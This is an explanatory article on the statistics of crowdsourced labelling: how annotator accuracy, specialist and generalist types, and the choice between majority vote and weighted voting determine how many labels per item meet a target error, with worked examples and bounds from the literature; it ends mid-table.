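# How many labels per item are needed when annotators differ by type

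## Why items get several labels, and how annotator types are modelled

Crowdsourcing means collecting answers from many people, usually over the internet. Companies and researchers use it to label data for machine learning, asking, for example, whether a web page is suitable for children or whether a scan shows a nodule. Single answers are often wrong because people misread the question, hurry or lack the knowledge. Buyers of labels therefore ask several people the same question and combine their answers into one.

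The buyer has to decide how many people to ask before the work starts, and usually without knowing who they will be. Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves (2021), in *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing*, note that buyers have little information about the background or credentials of the people who answer. In practice the decision is often a single setting in a form. Ground Truth, a labelling service of Amazon's cloud division AWS, requires the buyer to enter a number from 1 to 9, according to AWS's *HumanTaskConfig*. The defaults in AWS's *Enhanced data labeling* are three people for classifying a text or an image and five for drawing a box around an object. Beyond that, AWS offers the general advice that more people can make the labels more accurate and will make them more expensive: three labels on each of 600 images mean 1,800 tasks to pay for. (The service has taken no new customers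 since July 30, 2026, according to AWS's *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*, though existing customers can go on using it.)

Whether three labels are enough depends on how accurate the annotators are, how the buyer combines their answers, and how many mistakes the buyer can tolerate. The theory uses a simplified problem in which each item is a question with a true answer of +1 (yes) or −1 (no), and n people, called annotators, label it. The simplest way to combine the n labels is majority vote, which counts every annotator equally and picks the label that most of them gave. Hettiachchi and colleagues call this rule naive but widely used, and warn that it can fail when only a handful of very accurate people know the right answer.

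The buyer also sets a target error, ε, which is the largest acceptable expected share of items with a wrong combined label. With ε = 1% and 10,000 items, the buyer accepts up to 100 wrong labels on average. Getting every label right is a far stricter goal. If each combined label has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 10,000 are right is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. A 99% chance of a flawless dataset would require an error rate of about one in a million per item. Training data is usually still useful with some wrong labels, so the expected share is a more natural measure for it, and research on annotator types mostly uses this measure.

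### One accuracy per annotator: the Dawid–Skene model

Majority vote uses only the labels on the item in question, as Shah and Yu (2018) point out in *Reducing Crowdsourcing to Graphon Estimation, Statistically*. The same annotators have usually labelled other items too, and those labels can help the buyer judge how far to trust them on this one.

The standard way to use that record predates crowdsourcing. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) dealt with errors in patient records and showed how to estimate each observer's error rates even when nobody knows the patient's true response. Its method, the EM algorithm, estimates the true answers from the current guess at each observer's accuracy, re-estimates the accuracies from those answers, and repeats until the estimates settle. Ground Truth uses a variant of this method by default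 to combine labels for images and text.

In the full Dawid–Skene model, each annotator has a separate probability of giving each answer for each possible true answer. Theoretical work on yes-or-no questions mostly uses a one-parameter version, and "Dawid–Skene model" refers to that version from here on. Annotator j is right with probability p_j on every item, regardless of its topic or whether its true answer is +1 or −1. Labels are right or wrong independently of one another. Once the buyer has estimated the accuracies, the best way to combine the labels is a weighted vote that gives more weight to more accurate annotators.

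The weak point is the phrase "on every item." Kim, Lee and Chung (2021), in *A Worker-Task Specialization Model for Crowdsourcing*, give the example of people judging photographs of athletes, where someone who knows nothing about baseball may still be an excellent judge of basketball players. To test this, they hired 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They showed each person 400 photographs, 100 from each of four sports, and asked whether the athlete was over 30. They then grouped the annotators by how often each had been right on each sport. The table gives each group's share of correct answers, rounded, with a column average added at the bottom.

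| Photographs | Football group | Baseball group | Soccer group | Basketball group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 89% | 47% | 54% | 53% |
| Baseball | 61% | 90% | 55% | 45% |
| Soccer | 48% | 55% | 90% | 52% |
| Basketball | 53% | 45% | 52% | 95% |
| Average | 63% | 59% | 63% | 61% |

A model that gives each annotator a single accuracy can use only something like the bottom row, where all four groups have similar, mediocre accuracy. Its weighted vote would therefore be close to a plain majority vote, even though for every photograph some group is right about 90% of the time.

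Kim and colleagues used the same answers to sort the annotators and to measure them, which overstates each group's accuracy on its own sport. But this effect is too small to explain the pattern. A person who guessed on all 400 photographs would score about 55% on their luckiest sport, well below 90%.

Several researchers have tried to fix the simpler model by adding a difficulty score for each item. Kim and colleagues object that these models still rank annotators in a fixed order of skill, so whoever is better on one item is better on all of them. The athlete data do not fit such a ranking.

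### The d-type specialization model

The d-type specialization model assigns each item and each annotator to one of d types instead of using a single accuracy. Shah and Yu introduced a simple version in which all types are equally common. An annotator is right with some probability p above 1/2 when the two types match, and guesses at random otherwise. *Crowdsourced Labeling for Worker-Task Specialization Model* (Kim and Chung, 2020) covers the case where annotators can do better than guessing outside their own type, with an accuracy q that is at least 1/2 but lower than p. Kim, Lee and Chung then allowed any pattern of accuracies from 1/2 to 1.

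Their general version has three ingredients:

- The item distribution μ, where μ(t) is the probability that an item has type t.
- The annotator distribution ν, where ν(w) is the probability that an annotator has type w.
- The accuracy matrix Q, where Q(t,w) is the probability that an annotator of type w labels an item of type t correctly.

The model draws a type for each item from μ and, separately, a type for each annotator from ν. An annotator of type w labels an item of type t correctly with probability Q(t,w). The model uses the same number of types, d, for items and annotators, but some types can have probability zero, so it can also represent, for example, three item types and two annotator types.

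The model makes a few assumptions, some safer than others. One is that all annotators of the same type are interchangeable. Mandal, Kong and colleagues (2023) avoid this assumption in *Spectral Clustering for Crowdsourcing with Inherently Distinct Task Types*. Their items are either easy or hard, and each annotator has a personal accuracy on each kind. Their motivating example is radiology, where some nodules are harder to spot because of their size, shape or the image resolution. Their model is more flexible, but it assumes that every annotator labels every item, and it suits an institution that hires professionals to label a whole dataset. A buyer who keeps receiving labels from unfamiliar annotators can more plausibly guess the mix of types than each person's skills.

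The assumption that no type of annotator does worse than a coin flip on any type of item holds only roughly in practice. Kim and colleagues ran a second experiment with scenes from Netflix titles, and across the two datasets 8 of the 32 measured accuracies were below 50%, the lowest at 44.5%. These departures are small, but a large one would be a serious problem for majority vote, because adding annotators who are usually wrong makes the combined label worse.

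Finally, the model assumes that labels are independent once the annotator and item types are fixed. Annotators can still tend to be wrong on the same items, because some types of item are harder for everyone. The model excludes any further connection between their mistakes, such as when a photograph misleads most people who see it. Mistakes of that kind need separate treatment.

### A running example

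Suppose that 30% of the annotators in a pool are specialists and 70% are generalists, that 80% of the items are easy and 20% are hard, and that the buyer wants a target error of 1%. These invented numbers are simple enough to follow through every step of the theory. The table below shows the accuracies, with the last column for an annotator picked at random from the pool.

| Item type | Share of items | Specialist (30%) | Generalist (70%) | Random annotator |
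|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 95% | 85% | 88% |
| Hard | 20% | 85% | 55% | 64% |

In the notation of the model, ν(specialist) = 0.3, μ(hard) = 0.2 and Q(hard, generalist) = 0.55.

With one label per item, 16.8% of the labels are wrong. Majority vote over three labels, the default in Ground Truth, reduces the error to 9.1%. Over nine labels, the most the service allows, the error is still 3.9%, almost four times the target. Even with nine labels, 19% of the hard items are labelled wrongly, compared with 0.2% of the easy ones. Errors can be concentrated in the hard items even when the buyer meets the overall target. For example, an overall error of 1% could mean no errors on easy items and 5% on hard ones.

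Unlike in the athletes example, the order of skill doesn't change here, because specialists are better than generalists on both types of item. One accuracy per annotator is still not enough, because the same labels from the same people can favour different answers on hard and easy items. Suppose a specialist labels an item +1 and two generalists label it −1, and that both answers were equally likely beforehand. If the item is hard, the probability of seeing these three labels is 0.85 × 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 0.172 when the truth is +1, and 0.15 × 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.045 when the truth is −1. The specialist is probably right, by odds of nearly four to one. If the item is easy, the same calculation gives 0.021 for +1 and 0.036 for −1, so the buyer should side with the generalists.

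This calculation uses the maximum-likelihood rule, which chooses the answer that makes the observed labels most probable. The Dawid–Skene model can apply this rule only with each annotator's average accuracy, 93% for specialists and 79% for generalists. With those figures, it chooses −1 by a narrow margin for both easy and hard items, and that choice is usually wrong for hard ones. Mandal and colleagues prove more generally that, when items differ in type, a vote that gives each annotator one fixed weight can do much worse than one with separate weights for each item type.

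Adding a difficulty score for each item would not fix this either, because the usual version assumes that a harder item shrinks every annotator's advantage over a coin flip by the same factor. Here, the specialists' advantage falls from 45 percentage points on easy items to 35 on hard ones, while the generalists' falls from 35 to 5.

### What the buyer knows when combining the labels

The split-vote calculation assumed that the buyer knew who the specialist was and whether the item was hard. Often the buyer knows neither, and the number of labels needed depends heavily on which of three situations applies.

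In the most favourable case, the buyer knows the types and the accuracy matrix. Some buyers can get close to this by checking professional qualifications or testing annotators on gold-standard questions, to which they already have the answers. The type of an item may be obvious from its subject. Shah and Yu treat complete knowledge of the accuracies as an oracle, an ideal benchmark for rules that use less information. Even in this case, the buyer normally sets n before seeing which annotators are available. With three labels per item, 34% of the items in the running example would get no specialist.

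More often the types are unknown, but the same annotators label many items. Annotators who share a type tend to be right on the same items, so they agree with one another more than with other annotators. A clustering algorithm can use these patterns of agreement to group them. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 60 annotators all labelled the same 200 of 15,000 items for this purpose. The buyer may also know the items' types but not the annotators'. For example, the buyer can see which sport a photograph of an athlete shows without knowing which annotators have expertise in that sport.

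The hardest case is a crowd of strangers who each label only an item or two, when the items give no sign of their own type. No annotator then has a long enough record for the buyer to infer their type. A specialist's label on a hard item is much more informative than a generalist's, but the buyer cannot tell them apart and has to treat each as the label of a random annotator, who is right 64% of the time. The buyer can use only the number of votes on each side, and since no type does worse than guessing, the maximum-likelihood rule is majority vote.

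## How fast error falls for a fixed group of annotators

Suppose the buyer knows who will label an item and how accurate each annotator is on it. Annotator i is right with probability pᵢ, for i from 1 to n. The true answer is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and given that answer, the annotators make mistakes independently. For a single item, it doesn't matter whether an annotator's accuracy comes from their type or is particular to them. Later sections cover groups drawn at random from a pool and accuracies that the buyer has to estimate.

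### The best rule is a weighted vote

The maximum-likelihood rule compares two probabilities: that of the observed labels if the truth is +1, and that of the same labels if the truth is −1. Take one annotator with accuracy p who answers +1. This label has probability p if the truth is +1 and 1 − p if it is −1, so it favours +1 by a ratio of p/(1−p). An answer of −1 favours −1 by the same ratio. Because the annotators are independent, the ratios multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The rule is therefore a vote in which annotator i has the weight

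wᵢ = ln(pᵢ/(1−pᵢ)),

and the combined label is +1 if the people who answered +1 have more total weight than those who answered −1.

These weights are the log-odds that each annotator is right. No other rule has a lower probability of error under these assumptions. Berend and Kontorovich (2015), in *A Finite Sample Analysis of the Naive Bayes Classifier*, credit Nitzan and Paroush with stating the rule in 1982 and trace it to Neyman and Pearson's 1933 theory of hypothesis testing. The same formula is now used to combine the answers of several language models, and *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives a similar derivation for that case.

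An annotator who guesses has weight 0. The weight is 0.41 at 60% accuracy, 1.39 at 80% and 2.94 at 95%. It is negative below 50%, so the label counts as evidence for the opposite answer. On a hard item in the running example, a specialist has weight 1.73 and a generalist 0.20, so one specialist outweighs eight generalists. On an easy item, a specialist has weight 2.94 and a generalist 1.73, so two generalists outweigh one specialist.

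Here is a panel of five in which the rule overrules the majority:

| Annotator | Accuracy | Weight | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 2.20 | +1 |
| B | 70% | 0.85 | −1 |
| C | 70% | 0.85 | −1 |
| D | 60% | 0.41 | +1 |
| E | 60% | 0.41 | −1 |

Majority vote picks −1 by three to two, but the weighted vote picks +1 by 2.60 to 2.10. The odds that +1 is correct are about 1.65 to one.

Over many such items, majority vote would be wrong 15.6% of the time, while A alone is wrong 10% of the time, so a buyer who pays for four more opinions and counts them all equally ends up with worse labels. The weighted vote is wrong 9.5% of the time. The extra labels help it only a little because it follows A unless all four of the others disagree with A, which is rare.

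If A were slightly more accurate, at 93%, the buyer could ignore the other four annotators. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) works out when the best rule is to copy one participant by considering the case where everyone else agrees on a different answer. With two possible answers, copying is best when that participant's weight is larger than the sum of the others. The other four weights here add up to 2.51, which corresponds to an accuracy of 92.5%. When all the accuracies are equal and above one half, the weights are equal too, and the best rule is majority vote.

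### An upper bound on the error

With five annotators, it is easy to compute the error by going through every pattern of labels and adding up the probabilities. For planning, a formula for the error as a function of the number of annotators, n, is more useful. Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016) derive one in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing*.

Assume the truth is +1; the other case is symmetric. Let R be the probability of the observed labels if the truth were −1, divided by their probability if the truth is +1. The maximum-likelihood rule can make a mistake only when R is at least 1.

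Markov's inequality limits how often this can happen, because the chance that a non-negative quantity is at least 1 is no larger than its average. For any positive power t, R is at least 1 exactly when Rᵗ is at least 1, so the error is at most the average of Rᵗ. We can choose the t that makes this average smallest. Using R itself, which is the case t = 1, gives no useful bound because the average of R is exactly 1.

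Since the annotators are independent, the average of Rᵗ is a product with one factor for each of them. An annotator with accuracy p gives the right label with probability p, which multiplies R by (1−p)/p, and the wrong one with probability 1−p, which multiplies R by p/(1−p). The factor is therefore

p¹⁻ᵗ(1−p)ᵗ + (1−p)¹⁻ᵗpᵗ.

At t = 0 and t = 1 this equals 1. Replacing t with 1−t only swaps the two terms, and the curve between the endpoints is convex, so its lowest point must be in the middle, at t = 1/2. There both terms equal √(p(1−p)), and their sum is the Bhattacharyya coefficient b(p) = 2√(p(1−p)). For an annotator with 90% accuracy, for example, the factor is 1 at t = 1, 0.69 at t = 1/4 and 0.60 at t = 1/2. The best power is the same for every annotator, whatever their accuracy, so nothing is lost by using a single t for the whole group. The result is

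error ≤ b(p₁) × b(p₂) × … × b(pₙ).

*Sharp bounds on aggregate expert error* (Kontorovich and Avital, 2024) gives a shorter argument that also halves the bound. For each pattern of labels, the rule chooses the answer that makes the pattern more probable, and it is wrong when the other answer is true. Its error is therefore half the sum, over all patterns, of the smaller of the two probabilities. The smaller of two probabilities is never larger than the square root of their product, and these square roots add up to the same product of coefficients, so the error is at most half of b(p₁) × … × b(pₙ). If a share θ of the items have the answer +1, the half becomes √(θ(1−θ)), which is 0.3 when 90% of the items have the same answer.

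Each additional annotator multiplies the bound by b(p), which is 0.60 for someone with 90% accuracy and 0.98 for someone with 60% accuracy. It takes 25 annotators with 60% accuracy to shrink the bound as much as one with 90% accuracy, although their weights, 0.41 and 2.20, differ only by a factor of 5.4. For an annotator who beats a coin flip by a small margin δ, the weight is about 4δ and −ln b(p) is about 2δ², so halving the margin halves the influence of a single vote but quadruples the number of votes needed.

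The coefficient is also symmetric around 50% accuracy. As Gao and colleagues note, an annotator who is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one who is right 90% of the time, if the buyer knows this and reverses the labels.

### Why the exponent cannot be improved

An upper bound might be far too pessimistic, so Gao and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same exponent. Errors are rare in a large group, and the probability of a rare event is hard to estimate. The proof therefore uses exponential tilting, which replaces the real probabilities with artificial ones that make errors common, and keeps track of the conversion factor between them.

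In this problem the artificial annotators are all fair coins. Write B for the product of the coefficients b(pᵢ). If the truth is +1, the real probability of any pattern of labels is equal to

B × (its probability under fair coins) × 1/√R.

An error occurs when R is greater than 1. Under fair coins ln R is symmetric around zero, so this happens about half the time. The factor 1/√R could be tiny, so the proof keeps only the patterns in which ½ ln R is between zero and L, where L is two standard deviations of ½ ln R. For these patterns, 1/√R is at least e⁻ᴸ. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity is far from its average, they make up at least a quarter of the fair-coin probability. The error is therefore at least ¼ × e⁻ᴸ × B.

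The last step is to compare the sizes of L and −ln B. Since ln R is a sum of n independent terms, its standard deviation grows like √n, but −ln B grows in proportion to n. In a large group e⁻ᴸ hardly affects the exponent. Gao and colleagues conclude that the lowest achievable error is

exp(−(1 + o(1)) × n × I(p)),

where o(1) stands for a term that shrinks to zero as the group grows and I(p) is the average of −ln b(pᵢ) over the annotators. The result holds if the accuracies stay away from 0 and 1 and n × I(p) grows without limit. For a target error ε, the number of labels needed is then

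n ≈ ln(1/ε)/I(p).

Earlier work established this formula only up to an unknown constant, which is little help in choosing between five labels and fifteen. The paper also covers items with more than two possible answers and annotators who confuse some answers more often than others. In that case the best power t need not be 1/2, and the pair of answers that the group finds hardest to tell apart determines the exponent.

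The number of labels needed depends on the logarithm of the target error, so lowering the target from 1% to one in a million only triples the number of labels.

### Labels needed when everyone is equally accurate

If all n annotators have the same accuracy p, the best rule is majority vote, and its exact error comes from the binomial distribution. *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) defines the required number of labels as the smallest odd n for which the probability of a wrong majority is no higher than the target. If a coin flip settles ties, an even number of labels is no more accurate than the odd number just below it, so four labels are exactly as accurate as three. The table compares this exact count with the bound for a target error of 1%.

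| Accuracy p | b(p) | −ln b(p) | Labels from the bound | Labels from the halved bound | Exact count for majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.980 | 0.020 | 226 | 192 | 133 |
| 70% | 0.917 | 0.087 | 53 | 45 | 31 |
| 80% | 0.800 | 0.223 | 21 | 18 | 13 |
| 90% | 0.600 | 0.511 | 10 | 8 | 5 |

Raising annotators' accuracy from 60% to 70%, perhaps with clearer instructions, cuts the number of labels needed by about three quarters. Nine labels per item, the most that Ground Truth collects, reach a 1% error only if the annotators are right at least about 83% of the time.

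The bound asks for between one and a half times and twice as many labels as are really necessary. A buyer who followed it at 80% accuracy and bought 21 labels per item would get an error of about 0.1%, ten times better than the target. The reason is a factor that the bound leaves out. For a large odd n, the exact error of majority vote is close to

b(p)ⁿ × √(2/(πn)) × √(p(1−p))/(2p−1).

The bound b(p)ⁿ omits a factor that shrinks like 1/√n. This factor arises because a wrong majority usually wins by only a vote or two, and any particular margin becomes less likely as n grows. With 13 annotators at 80% accuracy, the bound is 5.5% and the exact error is 0.7%.

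This missing factor does not change the exponent, so it matters less as the target gets stricter. For an error of one in a million at 80% accuracy, the bound gives 62 labels and the exact count is 51. But most buyers want an error of a few percent from a handful of labels, and for them the formula is better for comparing groups of annotators than for setting n. When the accuracies are known and equal, the exact count is easy to compute instead.

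### Bounds for small groups of mixed accuracy

Gao and colleagues' lower bound is a statement about large groups, because the size of the o(1) term is unknown. Berend and Kontorovich had already found upper and lower bounds that hold for a group of any size. They use a quantity they call the committee potential, Φ, which is the sum of (pᵢ − ½)wᵢ over the annotators, and prove that the error is

- at most exp(−Φ/2), and
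- at least 3/(4[1 + exp(2Φ + 4√Φ)]).

Berend and Kontorovich prove the upper bound with an inequality due to Kearns and Saul. They show that the more obvious choice, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a very loose bound when accuracies differ a lot. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent bounded quantities is likely to fall from its average. If one member of a good panel becomes nearly perfect, the true error approaches zero, but Hoeffding's bound levels off at about 0.61. This happens because the inequality uses only the range of each person's weighted vote, so the huge weight given to a nearly perfect annotator counts as added uncertainty. The Kearns-Saul inequality is sharper because it also accounts for how rarely such a person is wrong.

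The two exponents, Φ/2 and roughly 2Φ, differ by a factor of four. No single function of Φ could close this gap entirely, because each bound is nearly exact in some situation. The upper bound has nearly the right exponent for a large group of identical annotators who are barely better than a coin flip. At 60% accuracy, it requires 228 labels for a 1% error, while the Bhattacharyya bound requires 226. The lower bound has the right exponent for a single annotator who is almost always right.

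Kontorovich and Avital later found much tighter bounds for small groups. Their upper bound is half the product of the coefficients, and their lower bound is that number multiplied by exp(−½√(w₁² + … + wₙ²)). They credit Gao and colleagues with the form of both bounds when the two answers are equally common, and they improve the constant in the lower bound. For the panel of five from the beginning of this section, the bounds compare as follows.

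| | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Berend and Kontorovich | 0.06% | 52% |
| Kontorovich and Avital | 6.7% | 24% |

The true error is 9.5%. The buyer learns almost nothing about this panel from the first pair of bounds, since a coin flip would have an error of 50%. The second pair at least shows that the panel cannot reach a target of 5%, no matter how the buyer combines the labels.

Kontorovich and Avital also allow an annotator's accuracy to differ between items whose true label is +1 and items whose true label is −1. Their upper bound then uses the average of the two accuracies. An annotator who correctly labels 95% of the +1 items and 70% of the −1 items counts as 82.5% accurate.

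### What majority vote loses

Majority vote needs no knowledge of anyone's accuracy, which is a large part of its appeal. To find the price, Gao and colleagues repeat the Markov argument with the plain count of votes instead of the likelihood ratio. The exponent for majority vote is

J(p) = −min over t in (0, 1] of the average of ln(pᵢt + (1−pᵢ)/t).

An annotator's term is smallest when t = √((1−pᵢ)/pᵢ), where it equals ln b(pᵢ). If each annotator could have their own t, J(p) would equal I(p). Majority vote uses a single t for all of them, and no single t minimizes every term when accuracies differ. The two exponents are therefore equal only when all the accuracies are equal, and otherwise J(p) is smaller.

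For example, if half the annotators in a group have 90% accuracy and half have 60%, I(p) is 0.266 and J(p) is 0.168. For a 1% error, the bounds require 18 labels with the weighted vote and 28 with majority vote.

When no annotator is much better than a coin flip, the optimal exponent is about twice the average of the squared margins (pᵢ − ½)², and the exponent for majority vote is about twice the square of the average margin. The two therefore differ by about twice the variance of the accuracies. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), a paper on combining verdicts from language models that act as judges, proves the corresponding result for Hoeffding's bounds. In a group split evenly between 55% and 65% accuracy, the approximation implies that majority vote needs about 25% more labels than the optimal rule. Ignoring differences in skill therefore adds relatively few labels when the differences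 are modest, but many when a few real experts work among many near-guessers.

Majority vote can be suboptimal even when all annotators are equally skilled. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026) mostly study annotators who are all alike, and ask when majority vote gives the same answer as the best possible rule on every item. If each annotator is wrong with probability ϱ, below one half, the two rules agree exactly when the share of items whose correct answer is +1 lies between ϱ and 1 − ϱ.

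When one answer is more common, the best rule gives it a head start equal to the log-odds of its share. Each vote is weighted by the log-odds of the annotator's accuracy. With an odd number of equal votes, the narrowest win is by one vote, so the head start can overturn it only if the common answer's share is larger than an annotator's accuracy. This condition doesn't depend on the number of annotators, though Purificato and colleagues show that the difference in accuracy fades as more of them are added.

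In one simulation, three annotators who are each 70% accurate label a set of items, 80% of which have the same true answer. Majority vote is right 78.6% of the time, and the best rule is right 84.1% of the time. Giving every item the common answer without looking at any labels would be right 80% of the time, more often than majority vote. This matters for tasks such as finding rare harmful posts, where nearly all items have the same answer.

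Majority vote can also fail when annotators are better at recognising one answer than the other, even if both answers are equally common. Suppose again that they recognise 95% of the true +1 items and 70% of the true −1 items. They rarely miss a +1, so a label of −1 is strong evidence and has a weight of 2.64, while a label of +1 has a weight of only 1.15. If two people answer +1 and one answers −1, the best choice is −1.

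Purificato and colleagues found that majority vote lost little accuracy on real data. In the SP dataset, where annotators were right on 57% of the items in one class and 65% in the other, majority vote was 88.7% accurate, compared with 89.1% for their supposedly optimal benchmark rule. However, the benchmark uses the same average error rates for every annotator, so it cannot measure what majority vote loses by ignoring differences between them. A method that estimated a separate weight for each annotator did better than the benchmark on the same data, with 90.4% accuracy.

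More labels do not always drive the error to zero. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) examines when they do, in order to show that the gap between demographic groups in the combined labels approaches the gap in the true answers. Under the best rule, the error goes to zero if the sum of (pᵢ − ½)² grows without limit as annotators join. This follows from the Bhattacharyya bound, since −ln b(p) is always at least 2(p − ½)². The condition holds if people who are better than guessing by some fixed margin keep joining, even if they are a small minority.

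Their condition for majority vote is much stricter, because it must hold even when some annotators are usually wrong. If the good annotators are right at least 80% of the time and the others might be wrong every time, the good ones must make up more than 62.5% of the crowd. If the good ones are right only 60% of the time, they must make up more than 83%.

The error of majority vote can level off above zero even when no annotator is worse than a coin flip. Suppose a buyer hires the best annotators first and then has to accept weaker and weaker ones, so that the i-th annotator's margin over a coin flip is 0.25/√i. The first is right 75% of the time and the hundredth 52.5%. The sum of squared margins grows slowly but without limit, so the error of the weighted vote tends to zero. But the error of majority vote levels off at about 16%, because the correct answer's expected lead and the random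 variation in the count grow at the same rate.

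## How the mix of annotator types sets the number of labels

On most platforms the buyer cannot choose who labels an item. Annotators come from a large pool, and the buyer knows at most how common each annotator type is. The bound for a fixed group extends to this case in one step, which is easiest to see for items of a single type t, such as the hard items in the running example.

Suppose that the n annotators for an item come from the pool independently, so that each has type w with probability ν(w). Once they have arrived and the buyer knows their types, the bound on the error is the product of their n Bhattacharyya coefficients. Kim and colleagues average this product over all the groups that might have arrived. Because the annotators' types are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages, and each factor has the same average:

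B(t) = the sum over w of ν(w) × b(Q(t,w)).

With n labels per item, the error on items of type t is at most B(t)ⁿ, so n = ln(1/ε)/(−ln B(t)) labels are enough for a target error of ε.

In the running example, 30% of annotators are specialists and 70% are generalists. On easy items, the coefficient is 0.436 for specialists and 0.714 for generalists, so B(easy) = 0.3 × 0.436 + 0.7 × 0.714 = 0.631. On hard items, the coefficients are 0.714 for specialists and 0.995 for generalists, so B(hard) = 0.911. For a 1% error, the formula gives 10 labels for an easy item and 50 for a hard one.

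Kim and colleagues prove that the exponent −ln B(t) cannot be improved by deriving a lower bound with the same exponent. They use the tilting argument for a fixed group and then average over types. As with the fixed group, the lower bound is weak when there are few labels. For the hard items, it rules out only one or two labels, although about 30 are needed.

### What the buyer gains from knowing who is who

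The calculation assumes that the buyer knows each annotator's type when combining the labels. If the buyer doesn't know the types and each person labels only this one item, the labels are as informative as those from n identical annotators with the pool's average accuracy, which is 88% on easy items and 64% on hard ones.

The maximum-likelihood rule is then majority vote. Its bound uses b(0.88) = 0.650 for easy items and b(0.64) = 0.960 for hard items, which gives 11 labels per easy item and 113 per hard item. A buyer who knows the types but still uses majority vote needs the same number of labels.

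Knowing annotators' types saves one label out of 11 for easy items and more than half the labels for hard items. The exact counts for hard items are lower, about 30 with known types and 67 without, but the ratio is similar.

The reason is the shape of the coefficient b(p) = √(1 − (2p−1)²), whose graph is a half-ellipse that is highest at 50% accuracy. Because the curve bends downwards, the average of b over several accuracies is never larger than b at the average accuracy. The gap grows as the accuracies move further apart. Specialists and generalists differ by 10 percentage points on easy items and by 30 on hard ones. If every annotator were 64% accurate on hard items, the buyer would need 113 labels with or without knowing the types.

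The athlete photographs show how large the effect can be with real people. The four groups of annotators labeled football photographs correctly 89%, 47%, 54% and 53% of the time. If the groups were equally common, the bounds imply that a 1% error would take about 195 labels per photograph with majority vote and about 46 with known types. Asking only the football group would take 10. These figures are somewhat too low because the 89% is an overestimate.

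When annotators' types are hidden, it is also easy to check whether majority vote is still the best rule if one answer is more common than the other. Purificato and colleagues' condition for identical annotators applies, with the pool's average accuracy in place of an individual annotator's. On easy items, majority vote is optimal if +1 is the answer for between 12% and 88% of items. On hard items, the range is only 36% to 64%.

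### Random draws compared with fixed quotas

Some buyers can control the mix, such as a hospital that assigns three senior and seven junior readers to every scan. With such quotas, the shares of the types in each group match those in the pool exactly, so the bound for a fixed group applies directly. Its exponent is the average of −ln b(Q(t,w)) over the types, while the exponent for random draws is −ln of the average of b(Q(t,w)). Because −ln is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the exponent with quotas is always at least as large.

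Quotas also help majority vote, because they make the number of correct votes vary less. With quotas, its exponent is J(p) from Gao and colleagues. Singer and colleagues note that the upper bounds with both exponents hold for a group of any size, since only the lower bounds need extra conditions. For a 1% error, the bounds give the following numbers of labels.

| | Known types, random draw | Known types, quotas | Majority vote, random draw | Majority vote, quotas |
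|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 10 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Hard items | 50 | 45 | 113 | 103 |

Quotas help because they exclude groups that happen to have too few specialists. With 50 labels on a hard item, a random group has 15 specialists on average. The bound on the error is 0.54% for a group with exactly 15 specialists, 0.10% with 20, and 2.8% with 10. Losing five specialists raises the bound much more than adding five lowers it, so the average bound over all possible groups is 0.93%, which is worse than the bound for a typical group. The groups that contribute most to this average have about 12 specialists.

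Unlucky groups are also a reason to draw new annotators for each item. If a buyer instead draws 50 people once and has them all label every hard item, the expected error is the same, but the quality of the whole dataset depends on that one draw. About 8% of such draws contain 10 specialists or fewer. With new annotators for each item, good and bad groups average out, and the actual share of wrong labels will be close to the expected share.

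Treating the draws as independent is an approximation when the pool is small. If a buyer picks 50 annotators from a pool of 60 that contains 18 specialists, the group must include at least 8 specialists, so the draw behaves partly like a quota.

Of the 45 labels in the table, 14 come from specialists and 31 from generalists. The specialists' labels account for nearly all of the reduction in the bound. They bring it down to 0.90% on their own, and adding the generalists' labels lowers it only to 0.77%. A buyer who can restrict hard items to specialists therefore needs 14 labels per item according to the bound. The exact count is 9, just within Ground Truth's limit.

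A buyer who wants only specialists to label the items has to pay to find them. If specialists make up 30% of the pool, finding 14 means screening about 47 people. If the buyer had to screen new people for every item, and each screening cost as much as a label, the screening and the 14 labels together would cost more than 50 labels from whoever arrived. Screening is worth the cost when it is cheap or when each specialist goes on to label many items.

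### A few perfect annotators among many guessers

The difference between the two rules is largest when a few annotators are very good and the rest guess. Suppose 10% of the pool are always right and the other 90% guess by coin flip. A perfect annotator has coefficient 0 and a guesser has coefficient 1, so B = 0.9 and the bound gives 44 labels for a 1% error.

Here, if at least one annotator in the group is perfect, the buyer copies that person's answer and is right. Otherwise all the labels are noise and the buyer is wrong half the time. With n labels, the error is therefore exactly ½ × 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 1% at 38 labels.

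Majority vote doesn't distinguish between annotator types, so it performs as if every annotator had the crowd's average accuracy of 55%. The bound for majority vote gives 917 labels, and the exact count is about 540. With nine labels, majority vote is wrong 38% of the time, compared with 19% for a buyer who can recognise the perfect annotators.

Quotas make an even bigger difference in this case. If every group of ten contains exactly one perfect annotator, and the buyer knows who it is, the error is zero, because errors in the random draw came only from groups with no perfect annotator.

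Suppose a share δ of annotators are reliable, with accuracy p, and the rest guess. Then B = 1 − δ(1 − b(p)). When δ is small, the exponent is close to δ(1 − b(p)), so the number of labels needed grows like 1/δ. Halving the share of reliable annotators roughly doubles that number, mainly because it takes twice as many labels to get the same number from reliable annotators.

With majority vote, the number of labels needed grows as 1/δ². The reliable annotators give the right answer an expected lead of δ(2p−1)n votes, while the random variation in the count is about √n. To keep the lead at a fixed multiple of that variation, the buyer has to quadruple n whenever δ halves. Kim and colleagues find the same two rates in crowds where each type of annotator either guesses or beats a coin flip by at least a fixed margin.

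The next table gives the labels that the bounds require for a 1% error when the reliable annotators are 90% accurate.

| Share of reliable annotators | Known types | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
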